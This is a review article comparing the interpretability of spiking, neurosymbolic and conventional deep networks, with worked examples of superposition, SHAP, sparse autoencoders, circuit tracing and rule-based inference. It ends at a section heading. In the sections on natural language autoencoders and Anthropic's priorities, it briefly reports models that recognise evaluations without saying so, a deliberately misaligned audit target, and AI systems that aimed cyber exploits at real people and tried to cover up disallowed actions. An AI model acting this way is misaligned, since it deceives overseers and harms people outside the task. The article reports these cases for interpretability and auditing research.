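# Interpretability of Neuromorphic and Neurosymbolic AI Compared with Conventional Deep Networks

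## Three kinds of system and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability is the study of how artificial intelligence systems produce their outputs and how well people can understand them. Most of the work concerns conventional deep networks, which are many-layered networks of continuous-valued units. Engineers train them by gradient descent, gradually adjusting millions or billions of numbers to reduce error. Most image classifiers are conventional deep networks, as are the transformers behind today's chatbots. Two other families of systems have a reputation for being easier to understand. Neuromorphic systems imitate neurons, most often by computing with brief pulses called spikes. Neurosymbolic systems divide the work between neural networks and explicit symbols, rules or programs. Researchers in both fields have described their designs as inherently interpretable, but other researchers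 disagree. Much of the disagreement is about which part of a system one wants to understand and what counts as understanding it.

### A layer, a spiking unit and a rule

Each layer of a conventional network forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The layer's output is h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W a table of weights, b a list of constants and f the nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, a ReLU unit with weights 1.0 and −0.6 and constant 0.1 computes 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 and outputs 0.6. A second unit, with weights −0.5 and 0.4 and no constant, computes −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 and outputs 0.

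Every step of this arithmetic is visible, but the 0.6 has no label to show what it represents. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that standard training optimises prediction and doesn't require units to have a meaning. A network may also store more features than it has units by representing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. With billions of weights, following the sums tells a reader almost nothing.

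A spiking neural network keeps the weighted sums and changes what happens to them. Each unit holds a quantity V, its membrane potential, which carries over from one time step to the next:

V(t) = βV(t−1) + input(t)

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, so the potential V leaks away without new input. When V exceeds a threshold, the unit, called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, emits an all-or-nothing signal called a spike, and V resets. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) traces this model to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor.

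With β = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 at every step, V is 0.4 after one step, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 after two, and 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 = 1.084 after three, so the unit fires at step 3. Versions of the model reset V differently after a spike. Eshraghian and colleagues subtract the threshold from V, while the liver-disease classifier in *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025) sets V back to zero. With this input, both conventions at first give one spike every three steps. A steady input of 0.1 or less never produces a spike, because the leak cancels the gain before V can pass 1.

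The timing of inputs also affects whether the unit fires. Two inputs of 0.6 in consecutive steps push V to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, and the unit fires. If the same inputs arrive five steps apart, V reaches only about 0.95, and the unit does not fire. Explaining a spike therefore requires knowing the unit's recent history as well as its present input. The output is simpler to read than a decimal number, since the unit either fired or did not, but the state that produced it takes more work to reconstruct.

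The basic neurosymbolic design has two parts. A concept extractor, usually a conventional network, turns the raw input into probabilities for named concepts. A reasoning layer then derives the answer from those concepts and the stated rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the two parts similarly, with the neural part generalising from partial and noisy data and the symbolic part reasoning over a predefined set of symbols.

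*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Given a camera image, the extractor might assign a probability of 0.95 to "red light" and 0.03 to "pedestrian". If these are rounded to true and false, the rule yields "stop" (some systems carry the probabilities through the rules instead). Anyone can then see that the car stopped for a red light and not for a pedestrian. The rule doesn't explain why the extractor produced 0.95, because that number came from ordinary layers of weighted sums, whose units have no names.

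### What the two labels cover

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who built analog circuits imitating neurons and synapses in the 1980s, coined the term "neuromorphic". It is now used more broadly, and Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* that how far a technology deserves the name is controversial. The term can refer to the chip, such as Loihi or TrueNorth, which saves energy by handling spikes as events. It can also refer to the neuron model, which ranges from leaky integrate-and-fire units to detailed simulations of ion channels.

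The wiring can also be the brain-like part. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model built as a network of locally interacting neurons, with a version that runs on ordinary graphics processors. The learning rule can be brain-like too. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Many spiking networks don't learn this way. A spike is a sudden jump with no usable derivative, so engineers often substitute a smooth approximation and train by gradient descent, as *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) explains.

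These choices are largely independent, and some matter much more for interpretation than others. Running a network on a different chip does not by itself give its units meaning. A spiking network trained with approximate gradients is optimised in much the same way as a conventional one, so its training gives no reason to expect its units to be more meaningful. Any case for readability has to come from the sparseness of the spikes, the wiring or the learning rule, and each needs its own evidence.

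"Neurosymbolic" covers at least as wide a range of systems. In some, the rules appear only during training, as a semantic loss that penalizes outputs that violate a constraint. After training, the rules are gone and a conventional network remains. Other systems build the same constraint into the model as a layer that still applies to every prediction. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) evaluates both uses side by side. Marra and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the rules explicit because a user can then inspect how the predicted symbols led to the output.

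A language model may hand the reasoning to separate software. In Logic-LM, one of the systems in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a language model translates a problem from ordinary prose into formal logic, and a deterministic solver finds the answer. If the solver reports an error, the language model repairs the translation and tries again. People can inspect the formal problem, but the network that wrote it is as opaque as any other language model. A single proof can also have both readable and opaque parts. NLProlog, which *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) takes as a representative case, builds its answers from readable proof steps, but the similarity scores used in each step come from text embeddings and are opaque.

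So the word "neurosymbolic" on its own does not tell a reader whether any rule is present when the system runs.

### Four things called transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. When comparing designs, it helps to distinguish four meanings: readable parts, a traceable answer, a faithful explanation and predictable behaviour.

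A system has readable parts if its components mean something to a person. Lipton calls this decomposability, and one of his examples is a decision tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The named concepts of a neurosymbolic system are meant to be readable in this way, as are the individual neurons or synapses of some brain-inspired models. A readable label can still mislead, because what the labelled part measures can depend on what else is in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

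An answer is traceable if a person can follow its derivation from input to output, even without understanding the whole system. Lipton observes that a decision tree may grow much faster than the path through it. A full binary tree twenty levels deep has over a million leaves, but reaching any one of them takes only twenty tests. Rules lose their advantage in transparency once there are enough of them. Lipton argues that none of linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees is intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

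A system's behaviour is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do with a new input. Even a complete black box can be predictable if it is regular enough. The related term "simulatability" has at least two senses. Lipton uses it for a person's ability to step through a model's whole calculation, whereas *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which an explanation helps someone, or another model, predict the outputs. Simulatability in the later sense measures how useful an explanation is, but not whether it describes what happened inside the model.

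### Faithfulness and intervention

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications and attached to a classifier will produce reasonable-sounding sentences, but nothing ensures that they describe how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

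Jacovi and Goldberg also show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

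What can serve as a test is intervention, which means changing a value in the system and observing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The value may be part of the input or something internal. Madsen and colleagues turn this into a definition. An explanation implies a predicted change in an output score; the experimenter then makes the intervention and measures the actual change. The explanation passes if

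|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. Return to the two-unit layer, and let the final score be twice the first unit plus the second, or 1.2. An explanation that credits the first unit with the entire 1.2 predicts that setting this unit to zero will lower the score by 1.2, and it does. With further nonlinear layers in between, the score might fall by only 0.3, and the explanation would fail at any reasonable tolerance.

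Madsen and colleagues add the condition that training must have prepared the model for the altered state. If we replace a word with a symbol that was absent from the training data, the result may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar input more than the role of the missing word.

Interventions matter because a network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's internal values. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which researchers removed the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech. BERT's performance at language modelling hardly changed, so it apparently did not depend on that information.

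The driving system shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Changing "red light" from true to false inside the reasoning layer removes "stop", as the rule predicts. This confirms, as expected, that the explanation is faithful to the rule. Testing whether the extractor's "red light" variable responds to red lights requires altering the image, for instance by painting out the lamp.

No single measurement determines how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful and call for evaluating faithfulness by degree.

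### The claim and its critics

Marra and colleagues say that neurosymbolic models can typically be regarded as "interpretable by design", provided that the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. They also accept that an explanation drawn from the rules is faithful only to the symbolic computation and does not show how the network produced its symbols. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* goes further and calls the symbols themselves "human-understandable by construction". Marra and colleagues' second condition is the harder one to meet. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) treats the link between symbols and the things they stand for as a core unsolved challenge of the field.

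Kosowski and colleagues make the corresponding claim for brain-inspired design, writing that the Dragon Hatchling is "designed for interpretability". They describe its activations as sparse and never negative, and report individual synapses that strengthen when a particular concept comes up in the text. Their claim is that parts of the model are readable, which does not yet make its answers traceable, since a person could recognise many such synapses without being able to follow how the model chose its next word.

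Not everyone who works on spiking networks shares the optimism. Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, call them "inherently opaque models", like traditional neural networks, and consider added explanations necessary, above all in critical applications with non-expert users. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the Dragon Hatchling is one architecture and Martinez Seras and colleagues are describing spiking networks in general. Still, specialists evidently do not consider a network transparent just because it uses spikes. Jacovi and Goldberg would put the burden of proof on anyone who does, since they treat inherent interpretability as "a claim until proven otherwise". Their cautionary example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of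 its input. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised a more radical objection in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*. He said that explainability was a "non-issue" and that networks did not need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols.

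Madsen and colleagues also claim inherent interpretability for Steerling-8B, a conventional transformer-based language model with neither spikes nor logical rules. They trained it on text labelled with more than 33,000 named concepts and routed part of each prediction through those concepts, so that each concept's contribution to an output is an exact term in a sum. Its scores on standard benchmarks are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They do not claim that people can understand the entire model. But if a conventional network can acquire named parts through training, researchers need to show that the rules or spikes in a neurosymbolic or neuromorphic system with named parts contribute something further.

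## How conventional deep networks are interpreted

Researchers can study a conventional network by scoring how much each input mattered, breaking the network's internal activity into features, tracing how one feature affects another, or changing internal values mid-calculation. More recently, they have trained language models to describe another model's activity in words. These methods have revealed facts about trained networks, but each can also give misleading results.

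### Why single units are hard to read

Most of this work assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, an idea set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature present at strength f adds f times its direction to the activations, and the dot product of the activations with that direction recovers f. If all the directions are at right angles, other features don't affect the result. But two units have room for only two such directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them.

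The smallest example has three features in two units, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Two neurons can represent three features as unit vectors 120° apart, and each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activations with its vector. The dot product of any two feature vectors is cos 120° = −0.5. If feature 1 alone is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which a ReLU removes. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activations sum to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right features remain, but at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

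The arrangement therefore works only when features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, an input that contains one of them contains another only about 2% of the time. However, each unit no longer represents a single feature. The first unit takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three and is polysemantic.

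Elhage and colleagues found such geometry in small networks they trained on artificial data. When features were often present, a network with two dimensions for five features gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a wide layer could in principle hold far more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

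Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced the effect in a network trained on real sentences. They took a layer of 8,192 neurons (this literature's term for units), only eight of which are active at a time, and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. Such a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neurons' axes also produce polysemantic neurons.

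Researchers now disagree about how tangled large networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdraws an example from image models that he helped discover and that introduced many researchers to superposition. He blames weak tools and faults in the early networks' architecture. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B at the company Goodfire, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main function. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

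*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on unrelated inputs, but its contribution is readable each time because it adds the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John. Changing a single neuron was usually not enough to make the model get a fact wrong, so even readable neurons do not make an answer easy to trace. If these findings hold up, conventional networks have more readable parts than most comparisons with other designs assume.

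### Scoring the inputs

Attribution can score the inputs directly instead of the internal units. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. In the two-unit layer from the previous section, the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, and the final score is twice the first unit plus the second. The second unit is off, so only the first contributes to the gradients, which are 2 × 1.0 = 2 for the first input and 2 × −0.6 = −1.2 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives attributions of 1.6 and −0.6.

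A gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes from the current input. In this layer, a small increase in the second input lowers the score, but once that input passes 1.5, the first unit is off and the second is on, so any further increase raises the score.

SHAP, a widely used alternative, borrows a formula from cooperative game theory for sharing winnings among players. It considers every subset S of the other inputs and asks how much the output v changes when input i joins them. With n inputs, the attribution is

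φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Computing v(S) requires replacing the missing inputs with some value. If that value is zero, the example layer scores 0.2 with neither input, 1.8 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 1.2 with both. Adding the first input raises the score by 1.6 when the second is absent and by 1.0 when it is present, so the first input's attribution is the average, 1.3. Adding the second input changes the score by 0 when the first is absent and by −0.6 when it is present, so the second input's attribution is −0.3. The attributions add up to 1.0, the difference between the score with both inputs and the score with neither.

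Gradient and SHAP thus give different explanations of a layer small enough to check by hand. SHAP's attributions also depend on the value used to replace an input. Using 0.5 instead of zero changes them to 0.6 and 0, because the second input now equals its replacement. All of these figures are correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives, and a user who sees only the scores may not know which alternative the software used.

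Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that both SHAP and the related method LIME often treat inputs as independent when they are not. With medical records, that can mean scoring a patient with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. The same review notes that equally accurate classifiers can yield quite different rankings of the inputs, though this may be because the classifiers really rely on different inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more troubling finding, that heatmaps of important pixels can show a convincing pattern that has little to do with the model's computation. SHAP also makes errors on spiking networks, and exact logical explanations can expose them. Even a correct attribution doesn't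 show what the network did with the word or pixel it identifies.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, one remedy is to unpack them into a larger space. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on a finished model's activations. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has far more entries than x, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry in a learned dictionary of directions, so x̂ rebuilds x from only K of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many inputs. Earlier versions kept all the entries and added a penalty to enforce sparsity:

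loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A larger λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by giving those passages to another language model to name it.

The triangle of features shows why some error can remain even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions exactly and also uses them to encode. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it assigns each a value of 0.5 and reconstructs only half of the vector. Shi and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for what autoencoders leave unexplained in real networks, and list it among the method's documented failures. An explanation built from the recovered features does not cover whatever the missing part does.

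Shi and colleagues judge that the features autoencoders recover support useful detection and steering in particular settings. It is much less certain that these features are the network's own units. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can change from one training run to another, although the subspace they cover together is reproducible. Two analysts using different random seeds could therefore identify different parts in the same model. An autoencoder may also split one of the network's features into several. Evaluations do not reliably detect these problems. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

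Korznikov and colleagues tested an autoencoder on a model whose correct decomposition was known. They built the model so that each layer's output is a sum of contributions from eight of 8,192 neurons, then trained an autoencoder that also used eight of 8,192 components. On average, the closest match to a true neuron's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. These conditions were about as favourable as an autoencoder could have, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right components.

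### Circuit tracing with replacement models

A dictionary of features does not show how the features interact. To understand that, researchers look for a circuit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the smallest part of a network's computation responsible for a given task. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layers of weighted sums and nonlinearities. MLPs make circuits particularly hard to trace. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that an autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing the feature through an MLP can produce an unmanageably large circuit.

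A transcoder gets around this by learning what the MLP does. It takes the MLP's input, not its output, and predicts the output through a sparse list of features:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the MLPs. They run it on a prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one is then the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them. For example, a feature active at 2.0 with a connecting weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The strongest links form an attribution graph. In one graph, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" might contribute to a third feature for discussion of basketball.

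*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews Anthropic's work and acknowledges that attribution graphs have produced circuits for a variety of behaviours in production language models. It also reports that the method did not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, a gap that later work has only partly filled. The weights between features were so noisy across inputs that clean circuits required a separate graph for each prompt. Each graph therefore explains the model's answer to one prompt and gives little assurance about its answers to others.

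A graph also describes the replacement model, which may compute its outputs differently from the original network. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, a transcoder matched the true neurons better than an autoencoder did, with an average similarity of 0.709 and about a quarter of the reconstruction error. The match was still far from perfect in a five-layer model. Researchers therefore have to test the graph on the original network.

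### Activation patching

The usual test is activation patching. Suppose a model must close a string of computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt that opens with a double quote and records its activations. The next run uses a corrupted prompt that opens with a single quote, but with one recorded activation copied in from the clean run. The fraction of the behaviour that this restores is

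(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A model might give a double quote a probability of 0.95 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the corrupted one. If patching an activation raises the second probability to 0.77, the activation restores 0.72 of the lost 0.90, or 80% of the behaviour. Ablation, a related test, removes a component by fixing its output at zero or at its average value. Researchers have used such interventions to find groups of attention heads that identify who received something in a sentence.

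Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the result of an intervention varies with how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and which score they choose. After an ablation, later components can also make up for part of the loss, to a degree that differs from input to input, so a small effect does not prove that the ablated component was unimportant. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

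Even a large effect from intervening on a component shows only that the behaviour depends on that component. Several explanations of what the component does may fit the same result, so the experimenter has to find an intervention for which they predict different outcomes.

### Translating activations into text

Experts must interpret the output of an autoencoder or a circuit tracer, which is part of the reason Anthropic gave in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) for developing a more direct method. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, which takes the place of the sparse list in an ordinary autoencoder. The other learns to rebuild the vector from the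 description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two copies together to make the rebuilt vector close to the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

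The training objective is also the method's weakness, because it rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the vector but does not explicitly reward true or readable ones. The descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models, but a fluent description of an activation may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

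A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. Each map is based on an average over positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some positions are noisy enough to distort that average. Grouping the activations and discarding the poor groups made the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

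### Conventional networks built to be easier to read

Another approach is to train the model so that it needs less untangling afterwards. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

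Sparse and dense models were compared on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The circuit for each task is the smallest set of components found that still performs it when every other component is fixed at its average value. The search for this set learns an on/off gate for each component and replaces the gate's sudden jump with a smooth approximation, much as engineers do when they train spiking networks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

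The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Freezing the rest of the model does little harm to performance, but removing the circuit harms it severely.

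A second circuit provided better evidence that the researchers understood the model. To decide whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and that a stray open bracket in a comment would cause the opposite error. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also misled the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability.

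Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More complex tasks still involve polysemantic nodes. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. To partly get around the computing requirements, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps between the two. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model switched to the other quotation mark.

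Small circuits can also be artefacts of the search. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicated the main results on English text and then looked for cases where the circuits mislead. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

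The same researcher ran the search 100 times with different random seeds on a task of choosing "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. All the search examples paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time. These experiments set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero usually gives smaller circuits and may give less faithful ones. The results are evidence against the search method, not sparse training itself. The criticism also doesn't apply to the bracket predictions, because Gao and colleagues tested the dilution effect on the full model.

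Korznikov and colleagues made a language model's activity sparse instead of its weights. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and all but the eight most active are set to zero for each word. To test how interpretable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict whether it would be active in new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers reached 66.7%, so the improvement came from the sparseness and not from the width.

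They also extracted circuits for individual predictions. Given a sentence in which hungry Jack "went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". Setting all but 11 neurons to zero keeps the probability at 95% of its original value, while removing only those 11 reduces it to about a fifth. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the 95% level, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

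The main drawback of making this model readable is width, since its MLPs are eight times as wide as those of an equally good dense model. A formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models implies that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep performance constant. The evidence comes from a tiny model whose neurons represent things like planning verbs, loud sounds and the moral at the end of a story, and nobody yet knows whether abstract reasoning would separate as neatly. The result still matters for brain-inspired models, because their claim to readable parts often rests on sparse activity, which an ordinary transformer can also have.

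### Anthropic's change of priorities

Both sparse designs are much smaller than commercial models, and a complete explanation of the models in use has become a more distant goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from full reverse-engineering in 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

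Anthropic's interpretability team followed on December 3, 2026. It had long tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the short timescale is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes its written reasoning a less dependable guide to its behaviour.

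Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens. Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Finding the cause often requires knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision.

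## Tracing an answer through explicit rules

Researchers have to discover what a conventional network computes, because nobody specifies it beforehand. In a neurosymbolic system, people write part of the computation as rules that anyone can read before the system runs. How far those rules explain an answer depends on what the system does with them after training and on how much reasoning they require.

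### From concepts to a decision

A probabilistic neurosymbolic system adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rules allow an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the formula as

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies K] p(c | x)

The input x might be a camera image, and y is a possible answer, such as "stop". K is the set of rules. Each c is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian", and p(c | x) is the probability the concept extractor gives that assignment for the image. The bracket equals 1 when c and y together obey the rules and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only assignments that allow the answer. Z is the total of these sums over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the answers' probabilities add up to 1.

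Suppose the extractor in the driving system gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the system treats the two as independent. The car must stop if either is present and otherwise go. There are four assignments:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
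| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to p(stop) = 0.92. It is quicker to subtract from 1 the probability of the only case without a reason to stop, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Z is 1 here because each row allows exactly one answer. If the rule required stopping for a red light or a pedestrian but did not specify what to do otherwise, the last row would allow both answers. The sums would be 1 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", which makes Z 1.08 and p(stop) about 0.926. The difference is small, but it comes entirely from the unspecified case.

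The result also depends on the independence assumption, which the traffic rule does not state. If pedestrians crossed only on red, the 0.2 probability of a pedestrian would add nothing to the 0.9 probability of a red light, and p(stop) would be 0.9. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice and that other neurosymbolic models let concepts depend directly on one another. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the system's designers assumed independence.

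The table shows that 0.72 of the 0.92 comes from a red light with no pedestrian. If a passenger sees that the light is green, the system can set p(red light) to 0 and run the rules again, which lowers p(stop) to 0.2, so the car goes. This requires no retraining, although the extractor will probably make the same mistake on the next similar image. Marra and colleagues suggest using such corrections to fine-tune the model.

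The formula can also be used to predict how much a correction will change the answer. With the pedestrian probability fixed at 0.2, p(stop) changes by 0.8 for each unit of change in p(red light). This relationship is linear, so lowering p(red light) from 0.9 to 0 lowers p(stop) by exactly the predicted 0.72. The explanation therefore passes the faithfulness test that Madsen and colleagues proposed, with a tolerance of zero. The gradient of the two-unit conventional layer did not guarantee that predicted and actual changes would match.

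### Are the rules still there when the model is used?

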